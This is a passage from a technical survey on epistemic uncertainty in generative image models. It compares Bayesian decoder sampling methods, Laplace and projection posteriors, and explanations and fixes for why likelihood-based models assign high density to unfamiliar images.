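Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, compared SGHMC with two other ways of sampling a VAE's decoder. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight by maximising a lower bound, much as a VAE learns q(z|x). SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights reached late in ordinary training. They drew 200 decoders with each method and compared an image's average density with the standard deviation of its log-density across the decoders.

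| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST: average | Spread | CIFAR-10 against SVHN: average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.404 | 0.996 | 0.597 | 0.900 |
| SGHMC | 0.404 | 0.996 | 0.604 | 0.925 |
| SWAG | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.603 | 0.713 |

The average fails because a single decoder can dominate it. The logarithm of an average of M densities is at most log M below the largest log-density, and for 200 decoders log M is 5.3 nats. If one decoder gives an unfamiliar image a high density, the logarithm of the average is nearly as high, however low the others are. The standard deviation of the log-densities reflects the disagreement between decoders. It also keeps growing as the log-densities move further apart, whereas D stays close to 1 once they differ by more than a few nats. Glazunov and Zarras chose the standard deviation after seeing how the older scores did on the same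 data sets, so it may do less well elsewhere.

In the first comparison, SWAG's decoders disagreed more about the familiar clothes than about the digits, so their spread was worse than guessing at telling the two apart. SWAG added almost nothing to the training time. Bayes by Backprop took up to five times as long to train as an ordinary VAE, and SGHMC was somewhat faster than Bayes by Backprop. At test time, all three methods need a separate density estimate from each sampled decoder.

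### Dropout and decoder ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout trains a network with ordinary dropout and keeps switching off random units when the network makes predictions, so each pass counts as a different sampled network. The user fixes the dropout rate, so the amount of random switching does not depend on how many images the model has seen. Miani and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Fashion-MNIST with a rate of 0.2 and found that its reconstructions varied more for the familiar clothes than for MNIST digits. The variance clearly separated the two groups, but it should have been higher for the digits, which the model had not been trained on.

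An ensemble gets its variety from different starting points. The method in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* has one encoder and S decoders, and trains them as follows:

1. Give each decoder its own random starting weights.
2. For every batch of images, pick one decoder at random.
3. Encode the batch, decode it with the chosen decoder, and take one gradient step on the ELBO for the encoder and that decoder.
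4. Repeat until training converges.

Each batch takes as much computation as in an ordinary VAE, but with ten decoders, each trains on only a tenth of the batches. The shared encoder makes the decoders comparable. Two VAEs trained separately can place the same digit at different latent points, so their decoders would produce different outputs at a given z even if both were accurate.

The uncertainty at z is the standard deviation across decoders, averaged over the n pixels:

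uncertainty(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ √[ (1/S) Σₛ (fₛᵢ(z) − μᵢ(z))² ]

where fₛᵢ(z) is the value that decoder s gives to pixel i, and μᵢ(z) is the average of these values over the decoders. If three decoders put a pixel at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it contributes 0.24, and a pixel on which they agree contributes nothing. In a two-dimensional latent space trained on three MNIST digits, the uncertainty generally grew with distance from the encoded images.

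Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg, who proposed the method, suspect that it underestimates uncertainty. Shortest paths in latent space, which should avoid uncertain regions, did not follow the data as closely as hoped. They attribute this to training all the decoders on the same images.

Shared data cannot be the whole explanation, because an exact weight posterior also uses every image. Ensemble members differ only in their starting weights and the batches they receive, and training can erase the resulting differences. In the two-weight example with fixed latent points, squared-error training takes every member to the same a and b, so the ensemble's variance is zero everywhere, although the exact variance is about 0.01 at z = 10. Neural decoders keep some of their initial differences where the data do not constrain them, which is why ensembles work at all, but nothing ensures that these differences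 are as large as the posterior's spread. The formula also divides by S instead of S − 1. For independent decoders, this makes the expected variance a third too small with three decoders and a tenth too small with ten.

### The Laplacian autoencoder

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in each weight, and a parabola is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian. A weight with curvature 400 gets a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05, and one with curvature 4 gets 0.5. For all the weights together, the approximation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ\*, with covariance H⁻¹, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ\*.

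Miani and colleagues first fitted such a Gaussian to an ordinary autoencoder after training. The variance grew with distance from the data, as it should, but had little meaningful structure within the images. They then developed the Laplacian autoencoder, which fits the Gaussian during training.

In this model, the Gaussian is over the weights of both the encoder and the decoder. Each sampled encoder maps an image to a different latent point, and the sampled decoders turn these points into a range of reconstructions. Unlike a VAE, the model has no prior over z and predicts no variance. The noise variance of its reconstructions is fixed at 1.

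#### Linearisation and the online update

Even with Gaussian weights, a neural network's outputs are not Gaussian. Miani and colleagues therefore replace the network f with its linear approximation around the current weights θₜ:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θₜ, x) + J(θ − θₜ)

The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every weight. Under this approximation, the reconstructions are Gaussian and the Hessian of the squared-error loss is exactly JᵀJ. This Hessian never has negative curvature, so the Gaussian always exists, whereas the original network's Hessian can have negative curvature.

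Each training step draws one set of weights from the current Gaussian, reconstructs a batch with it, and moves the mean θₜ to reduce the error. It then updates the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance:

Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)Hₜ + JᵀJ

Training on sampled weights changes where the network ends up. If weight j has standard deviation sⱼ and curvature hⱼ, the average loss is approximately

loss(θₜ) + ½ Σ hⱼsⱼ²

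so training also favours flat regions, where the sampled networks still reconstruct well. A Gaussian fitted afterwards has to take the curvature as it finds it.

The constant α gradually reduces the weight of old batches. Without it, the precision would keep growing as training revisits the same images, and the uncertainty would shrink to zero. But α also sets the level at which the precision settles, which is c/α if every batch adds a curvature of c. Miani and colleagues used α = 0.0001, which is equivalent to counting 10,000 batches. With 64 images per batch and 55,000 MNIST training images, each image counts about 12 times. Training on ten times as many images would leave the precision unchanged, although epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data.

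#### Keeping only the diagonal

For a network with a million weights, H has 10¹² entries. Keeping only the diagonal reduces this to a million, but computing the diagonal exactly still takes a lot of memory, because the method passes a matrix backwards through the network with one row and one column for every value in the current layer. At the output of a network for 64 × 64 colour images, that matrix has 12,288² entries, or about 151 million. On a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, the exact method failed at about 36 × 36 pixels.

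Miani and colleagues keep only the diagonal of this matrix too, a diagonal of 12,288 entries at the output. With this shortcut, memory and time grow linearly with both the number of pixels and the number of weights. The shortcut assumes the features within a layer are uncorrelated. A mixed version uses the exact calculation in the small layers around the latent space and the shortcut elsewhere.

They compared the options on a small autoencoder with two latent dimensions. The table includes a Kronecker-factored Hessian, a common compromise that represents each layer's block of H with two smaller matrices.

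| Hessian | Fitted | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error of the average reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker-factored | after training | 9,683.9 | 121.6 |
| Exact diagonal | after training | 283.3 | 27.1 |
| Approximate diagonal | after training | 232.0 | 26.6 |
| Exact diagonal | online | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| Approximate diagonal | online | 25.9 | 25.8 |

The approximate diagonal did as well as the exact one. Online training changed the likelihood greatly but the squared error very little. Fitting the Gaussian after training therefore produced sampled networks that reconstructed badly individually but well when many were averaged.

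The figures also suggest that the sampled networks disagree very little after online training. The reported log-likelihoods must leave out the constant in the Gaussian formula, which alone would be 720 nats for a 784-pixel image. They look like the average squared error of the individual sampled networks. If so, the difference between the last two columns is the variance among the sampled reconstructions. This variance is about 256 per image for the exact diagonal fitted after training, or a standard deviation of 0.57 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With online training it is 0.1, which is within the variation between runs. The remaining squared error of 25.7 corresponds to a typical error of 0.18 per pixel, and disagreement between networks accounts for almost none of it. The fixed noise variance of 1 is about 30 times the squared error per pixel.

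#### Half-masked digits and unfamiliar images

In one test of the uncertainty, Miani and colleagues hid the upper half of MNIST digits. The lower half of a 7 could also belong to a 9, so a good model should complete it in more than one way. They filled the hidden pixels with noise, then repeatedly encoded and decoded the image while holding the visible pixels fixed. They gave several completions to a classifier and averaged its predictions.

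| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| VAE | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Autoencoder with dropout | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble of five autoencoders | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Laplacian autoencoder, fitted after training | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Laplacian autoencoder, online | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The online method matched the ensemble's expected calibration error with only one trained model, and its worst bin was better calibrated. Neither was more accurate than the classifier alone. The VAE is a weak baseline. Its KL weight was 0.001, so training did little to make its encoded images follow the prior, and it was close to an ordinary autoencoder with noise. Its accuracy of 0.22 suggests that the completions were poor, which is a larger problem than their calibration.

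Miani and colleagues trained models on Fashion-MNIST and used MNIST as the unfamiliar data. The online Laplacian autoencoder separated the two data sets better than the other models did, by both log-likelihood and typicality, which measures how close an image's log-likelihood is to the usual value. The variances of its latent points and reconstructions also distinguished the data sets. This result is encouraging, but the models had only two latent dimensions, and MNIST digits are very different from clothes.

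The sampled encoders helped when labels were scarce. With 1 to 20 labelled digits per class, encoding each digit 100 times gave a nearest-neighbour classifier more examples, and the Laplacian autoencoder beat all the other models. Beyond 100 labels per class, the ordinary autoencoder caught up and eventually overtook it. On CelebA, with 64 latent dimensions and ten labelled images, the Laplacian autoencoder's overall accuracy across 40 facial attributes was 0.74, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary autoencoder.

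Miani and colleagues found that the improvements were larger for networks with many more weights than the task requires. They also found Bayes by Backprop too brittle for practical use, but Glazunov and Zarras obtained good results with it after adjusting the starting weights and training for 1,000 passes over the data.

### Why sampled weights ruin reconstructions

The very poor likelihoods after post-hoc fitting have two causes. A small example shows the first. Suppose a pixel's mean is the sum of 1,000 weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and 100 training images each provide a measurement of this sum with a noise variance of 0.01. The exact posterior variance of the sum is 0.0001. The individual weights remain very uncertain, but an increase in one is offset by decreases in others.

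A diagonal Laplace approximation ignores that compensation, so it overestimates the uncertainty at the training data. The curvature for each weight is 10,001, so its variance is about 0.0001. Independent draws of 1,000 such weights give the sum a variance of 0.1, which is a standard deviation of 0.32. The exact standard deviation is 0.01. The approximation can also underestimate the uncertainty away from the training data. At another latent point, the pixel might depend on the sum of the first 500 weights minus the sum of the last 500. The training images do not constrain this difference, so its exact variance is 1,000, but the diagonal approximation again gives 0.1.

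*Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) describes a general problem with diagonal Gaussian approximations to the posterior over a network's weights. When a network has more weights than the data can determine, the weights can change in some directions without changing the training predictions. If the data have little noise, the true posterior concentrates around these directions. A diagonal Gaussian is not aligned with them, so its samples change the training predictions. In a toy regression problem, the diagonal and similarly sparse approximations also missed the uncertainty between groups of data points, while a posterior that included all the correlations between weights captured it.

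Even with the correct correlations, a Gaussian over the weights of a nonlinear network can produce samples that give wrong predictions. Suppose that a pixel's mean is the product of two weights, w₁w₂, and that training has reached w₁ = w₂ = 1. Any pair whose product is 1 gives the same decoder, so all points on this curve fit the data equally well. A Gaussian can spread only along the tangent to the curve at (1, 1). A sample at w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5 lies on that tangent, but its product is 0.75. The linearised model still gives the correct prediction there, 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) = 1.

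This explains why linearised predictions often fix a failing Laplace approximation. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the failure to approximate posteriors treating different weights for the same function as if they were different functions. They also propose sampling the original network with a random walk that follows the geometry of the weight space instead of taking one straight Gaussian step, which improved the fit of the sampled posterior. Linearisation has a drawback for decoders, because each sample is the trained decoder plus a linear correction. Far from the trained weights, this can be very different from the neural decoder with the same weights.

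### Posteriors for larger networks

A Gaussian that includes all the correlations between weights takes too much memory and computation for most decoders. For P weights, the covariance has P² entries, and standard sampling methods take a number of operations proportional to P³. According to Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), complex distributions over the weights are computationally demanding, while simple ones have little or no advantage over a single network. Two recent methods keep the correlations without storing the covariance.

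#### Projecting onto the free directions

Miani, Roy and Hauberg draw a random perturbation of the weights and remove every part of it that would change the linearised network's predictions on the training data. The rest lies in the null space of the Jacobian, the set of directions in which these predictions stay the same. In the two-weight example, if all the training images were at z = 1, the method would keep a + b fixed and vary a − b. The variance of the predictions is exactly zero at the training points. For neural networks, it is very likely to be positive elsewhere, although the proof rests on strong assumptions. Zero variance suits data with little noise, but the method's use for noisy data is unresolved.

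The algorithm can compute the projection one batch at a time. It projects the perturbation onto the null space of one batch, then of the next, and keeps cycling through the batches. The result converges to a direction in the null space of every batch. For a network with few outputs, t cycles take about as much computation per sampled network as t passes of ordinary training.

This scheme does not scale to images. With 64 images of 784 pixels per batch, each projection requires inverting a 50,176 × 50,176 matrix. The 60,000 MNIST images also impose about 47 million constraints, one per pixel, so a decoder with a million weights would probably have no free direction left.

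Miani, Roy and Hauberg therefore developed a version for generative models that needs less computation because it preserves only the loss of each image. It has one constraint per image, so the matrix for a batch has 64 rows and columns, and the million-weight decoder keeps at least 940,000 free directions. But one constraint per image is weak, since a sampled decoder could move errors from one pixel to another without changing the loss. With a squared-error loss, the constraint also disappears for any image the decoder reproduces perfectly, because the gradient is a sum of the pixels' derivatives weighted by their errors, which are all zero.

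Their experiments with classifiers show this cost.

| | Single network | Full projection | Loss projection | Diagonal Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 2.643 | 0.465 |
| AUROC, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.714 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.726 |

Full projection was as accurate as the single network and better at recognising unfamiliar images. Loss projection recognised them best in this comparison, but on CIFAR-10 its predictions were worse than those of the diagonal approximation that the method was meant to improve on. It did scale to an image classifier with 28 million weights, trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, where it lowered the calibration error from 0.136 to 0.107, while accuracy fell from 0.726 to 0.716.

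#### Compressing the directions that the data determine

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, calculate the variance without drawing any networks. The Lanczos algorithm finds the k directions in weight space that the training data determine most strongly. If the columns of U are these directions and J is the Jacobian at a new input, the uncertainty score is

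‖J‖² − ‖JU‖²

The first term measures how strongly the weights affect the output, and the second measures the part of that effect that the data have determined. A high score means that the output depends mainly on directions in weight space that the data have not determined.

The matrix U is difficult to store because 100 directions for a network with 200 million weights take 20 billion numbers. The new method compresses each direction with a random transformation as soon as the Lanczos algorithm produces it, then discards the original. The size of the compressed directions grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. Finding k directions still takes about k passes over the training data.

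With a memory budget of three times the number of weights, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.80 for a linearised Laplace approximation that stored the directions uncompressed and 0.92 for an ensemble. On an ImageNet model with 200 million weights, it was the best method for seven of eight held-out classes, though its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.83. On a very small network trained on MNIST, its AUROC for Fashion-MNIST was 0.26, far worse than guessing, while diagonal Laplace scored 0.94. The saving in memory is therefore most useful for large networks.

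For a decoder, the method gives a variance but no alternative images, because it cannot draw samples from the posterior. It also needs a backward pass for every output, which is 12,288 passes per latent point if the decoder produces 64 × 64 colour images. Diffusion models would multiply this computation because they run a large network many times for each image.

Loss projection avoids this problem and produces whole decoders. Miani, Roy and Hauberg applied it to VAEs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, sampling decoder weights and plotting how much each pixel varied. The variation was highest along edges and contours. An ordinary VAE's noise variance has the same pattern, so the plots do not show that the samples capture something new. They did not measure coverage or the variance at latent points far from the data.

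## Model likelihood as a sign of unfamiliar data

Recognising unfamiliar images by how much sampled decoders disagree requires a density estimate from each decoder. A single model would be enough, and would need much less computation, if its density p(x) were reliably low for unfamiliar images. There is some reason to expect this, because a density must integrate to 1, so training that raises it at the training images has to lower it elsewhere. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system should decline to make predictions for low-density inputs, and deep generative models later made it possible to compute or closely approximate p(x) for images.

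### Reversed likelihoods

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on one collection of images and computed the densities the models assigned to test images from that collection and from another. The table gives their results for Glow, a normalizing flow, in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

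| Training data | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher density. An image in the second row has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 2,290 nats per image. A VAE and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, showed the same reversal on both pairs. Glow trained on CelebA faces also gave house numbers a higher density, and Glow trained on ImageNet did so for house numbers and CIFAR photographs. Constant-colour images had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Yet samples from that model never looked like house numbers, and a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower density.

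The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. It also persisted in a flow that changes volume by the same factor for every image, which rules out the volume term of the density as the sole cause. Averaging the densities of five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged, and Glazunov and Zarras found much the same when they averaged over sampled VAEs.

The effect also occurs in bacterial DNA sequences, where *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) found that background statistics distort the likelihood. It seems to be rare in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) investigates why.

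### Density is not probability

A density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions a region can be very dense and still contain almost no probability. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log-density at x is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant. A typical sample has ‖x‖² close to 1,000, so the origin is about e⁵⁰⁰ times denser than a typical sample. But samples lie in a thin shell about 31.6 from the origin, give or take 0.7. The probability of drawing one within half that distance of the origin is below e⁻³¹⁸, because the volume there is so small. In the same way, an image can have a high density and never appear among the model's samples.

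Density also depends on how one writes the data down. Under an invertible change of coordinates z = f(x), the density changes to

p(z) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Storing each pixel's brightness x as x² loses no information, but it divides the pixel's density by 2x. That divisor is 0.1 for a pixel at 0.05 and 1.8 for a pixel at 0.9, so the darker pixel's density rises by a factor of 18 relative to the brighter one's. For 784-pixel images, one with every pixel at 0.05 gains 2,266 nats of log-likelihood relative to one with every pixel at 0.9, which is enough to reverse many likelihood rankings.

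Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, proved that a suitable change of coordinates can rank points by density in almost any order, even if the model matches the true distribution exactly. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In one of their examples, about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The black pixels occupy a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white ones do, so both have the same density. A density threshold therefore misses the white pixels and flags only a few dark grey ones, which a viewer would hardly notice.

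The proof shows that density cannot guarantee the detection of unfamiliar data, but it does not explain why densities in ordinary pixel coordinates are so consistently higher for simple images. It also assumes that the true density is positive everywhere. If the distributions of photographs and house numbers did not overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap.

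### Why simple images have high densities

An identity from information theory helps to connect the proposed explanations. For images from any distribution Q,

average of −log p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ p)

The entropy H(Q) is the lowest average that any model could reach on those images, and the divergence is the amount by which a model's average exceeds that minimum. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a similar decomposition and shows that raising the entropy of the unfamiliar inputs improves detection.

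A Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on house numbers reached 2.057 bits per dimension on them, so the entropy of house numbers is at most about that. Their CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers, so the divergence is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model fits house numbers badly, but it still gives them higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs because house numbers have much lower entropy.

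#### Image complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an image's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file. Across a dozen data sets, this size correlated at −0.9 or stronger with the log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. In a controlled test, they averaged random noise over increasingly large blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. File size alone was about as bad as the likelihood at detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083.

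Nalisnick and colleagues offered a related explanation based on variance. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they sit nearer the centre of the distribution. Reducing the contrast of images raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts. But variance probably explains only part of the gap. A plain Gaussian with the mean and overall variance of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a log-likelihood about 270 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2,290 nats for Glow.

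#### Low-level features

The rest may come from what the networks learn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the coupling layers of flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Each layer keeps part of the image unchanged and uses it to predict the rest. It subtracts the prediction and multiplies the error by eˢ, and the values of s add directly to the log-density. If the error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, eˢ can be ten times larger, which adds 2.3 nats per pixel. Neighbouring pixels predict one another well in almost any picture, especially on a plain background. A flow trained on clothing accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits.

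Training does little to prevent a model from assigning high likelihood to unfamiliar data. If a model moved 1% of its probability from photographs to house numbers, the average log-likelihood of its training data would fall by only about 0.01 nats. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows can separate two data sets if trained explicitly to do so, but that ordinary training does not produce this ability. Detection improved when they restricted the capacity of the networks inside the coupling layers, and when they trained on high-level features instead of pixels.

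VAEs behave similarly. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, trained one VAE on clothing and another on digits. The two models' features were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in the later ones. The clothing model also reconstructed digits surprisingly well.

#### Low intrinsic dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) addresses why the model never generates the simple images to which it assigns such high likelihood. Simple images can vary in fewer directions, so they lie near a surface of lower dimension. The model's density can be very high in a thin layer around that surface even though the layer contains little total probability.

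Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The minor component has a small weight δ and a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the minor component is about ten times denser at its centre but produces only one sample in 100. Each further direction in which only the main component is wide would multiply the minor component's relative density by 1,000, so in an image space it could be denser even if δ were far too small for anyone ever to see a sample from it.

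A similar calculation works for the images above. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model gave a weight of one in a billion to a good model of house numbers. This would add 30 bits per image, or 0.01 bits per dimension, to the negative log-likelihood of house numbers. They would then have about 2.07 bits per dimension, and the model would still assign them far higher density than the photographs.

The explanations based on complexity, low-level features and intrinsic dimension are mostly compatible. Low-level features may explain how a model assigns high density to unfamiliar images, and intrinsic dimension explains how this can happen without affecting the model's samples. Kamkari and colleagues regard their work as complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues, but they disagree with accounts that blame a poor fit to the data, because they think the model need be wrong only in a region of negligible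 volume.

### Comparing the repairs

#### Typicality

If samples lie in a shell, a test can look for densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, flag a batch of M images if

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − average over the training data | > ε

and choose ε from held-out familiar images so that about 1% of familiar batches exceed it. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density of a sample has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so the origin is some 22 standard deviations too dense and fails the test.

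With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. Larger batches help because their averages vary less, but few applications receive unfamiliar images in uniform batches. For single images, Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided test of this kind and obtained an AUROC of 0.845 for house numbers and 0.458 for CelebA faces.

The test fails when two data sets have the same likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave pictures of letters nearly the same likelihoods as clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of the batches of letters, even with 25 images in each. Density of states estimation, one of the methods that *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares on brain recordings, uses several statistics together. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts,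 the density of the latent code and the volume term. Using all three can reveal differences that cancel in the total. In Nalisnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, house numbers had a lower latent density than the photographs but a higher volume term.

#### Likelihood ratios

Another approach subtracts an estimate of how easy the image would be for any model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains a second, background model on randomly perturbed copies of the data. Serrà and colleagues use a general-purpose image compressor, and their score is

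S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − (compressed size of x in bits)

with both terms divided by the number of dimensions. A high score means that the compressor describes the image better than the trained model does. A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because the volume factor cancels. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that the background distribution amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar data look like.

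The complexity score raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 with Glow. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with a PixelCNN model. The result also depends on the compressor. When Glow was trained on clothing, the AUROC for digits was 0.997 with one compressor and 0.493 with another. Background models are no more dependable. For house numbers, Havtorn and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.930 using a background model with PixelCNN and 0.265 with a VAE.

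#### Ensembles

Choi, Jang and Alemi, in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), trained several generative models and scored each image by the average of its log-densities minus their variance, which penalises images on which the models disagree. With five Glow models, they reported an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this with their own five Glow models, which scored the house numbers as high as the photographs or higher. With five PixelCNNs, the AUROC was 0.628. One possible reason is that the average log-density is thousands of nats higher for the house numbers, which can outweigh the variance penalty.

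#### Hierarchical VAEs

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables, with details such as edges in the lowest layers and broader content in the highest. Havtorn and colleagues compute the ordinary ELBO and then a second bound, for which they discard the encoder's values for the lowest k layers and sample those layers from the decoder's prior, given the layers above. Their score is the difference:

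score(x) = ELBO(x) − ELBO_k(x)

The difference between the two bounds is small for a shirt, because the upper layers contain enough information to recover most of the image, and large for a digit, which is reconstructed as something more like clothing. Both bounds contain log p(x), which cancels in the subtraction and leaves only errors in approximating the latent posterior.

The hierarchical score raised the AUROC for digits under a clothing model from 0.268 with the ELBO to 0.984. For house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model, it reached 0.891. Likelihood regret did about as well (0.988 and 0.875), but it requires refitting the encoder to each test image to measure the improvement. The figures for the hierarchical score are somewhat optimistic, because Havtorn and colleagues reported results for the k that best separated each unfamiliar data set. They also expect the score to fail when unfamiliar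 images differ from the training data only in low-level detail.

#### Density together with dimension

Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if both its density and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the latent code noticeably changes the image. They measured the AUROC of several detectors on the same trained models, including diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

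| Detector | Clothing, then digits | CIFAR-10, then house numbers | CIFAR-10, then faces | House numbers, then CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Flow: complexity score | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Flow: background ratio | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Flow: density and dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion: likelihood | 0.240 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
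| Diffusion: density and dimension | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 |

Each column names the training data and then the unfamiliar data. The last column is an easy case for the plain likelihood, and both ratio methods did worse than it there. The combined method did not, partly because its curve uses the best pair of thresholds at every false-positive rate, and ignoring the dimension is always an option. In practice, someone would have to choose the two thresholds without seeing the unfamiliar data. Faces remained difficult for every detector that used a general-purpose model. The normalised autoencoder did much better on them, but its design favours detection over the quality of the images it generates.

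#### Detectors from 2026

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises most earlier fixes for relying on one or a few statistics of the likelihood. It instead compares responses throughout the model.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a continuous normalizing flow to turn an image back into noise. If the image is familiar, its noise values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and one image supplies enough values to test this statistically. The test can catch unfamiliar images that a typicality test misses. For example, 3,072 values that are all either 1 or −1 have exactly the squared length expected of a Gaussian sample, and so an ordinary density, but a Gaussian sample would not consist of only those two values. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar data and lets the user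 set the rate of false alarms. On standard benchmarks and artificially altered images, Bomatter and colleagues found none of the usual bias towards simple images. Le Lan and Dinh's result still applies in principle, since a different flow with the same noise distribution could map an unfamiliar image to ordinary-looking noise.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea of typicality to features from large pretrained networks, using the gradient and curvature of the log-density. This follows the same reasoning as Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with high-level features. Detection then depends on what the pretrained network learned from other data, so success is weaker evidence about the generative model's own density.

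### Density and knowledge of the model

Even if likelihood identified unusual inputs perfectly, it would not measure the model's uncertainty. Suppose that observations come from a Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 1, and that the estimated mean is 0. The fitted density at x = 4 is 0.00013 whether the mean was estimated from four observations or four million, even though the standard error of the mean is 0.5 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second.

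The density still does not measure ignorance after averaging over the plausible means. With four observations and a flat prior, the averaged density at x = 4 is 0.00059, more than four times as high as without averaging. Uncertainty about the mean raises the density at this remote point, so a detector that flags low densities would be less likely to flag it.

The spread of the log-density across the plausible models shrinks as the amount of data grows. At x = 4, its standard deviation is about 2 nats with four observations and 0.002 nats with four million. At x = 0, it is about 0.18 nats with four observations. The spread is large when the model is poorly known and the input is far from the data. This is why disagreement among sampled decoders could separate digits from clothing when their average density could not.

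## Uncertainty in diffusion and flow models

Most current generators of images, videos and molecules are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into data over many small steps. Training a diffusion model starts by mixing a real example x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The noise level t typically runs from 1 to 1,000. Along the way ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x₁ is nearly clean and x₁₀₀₀ is nearly pure noise. A neural network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t. Generation runs backwards from pure noise:

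xₜ₋₁ = aₜxₜ − bₜε̂(xₜ, t) + ηₜ

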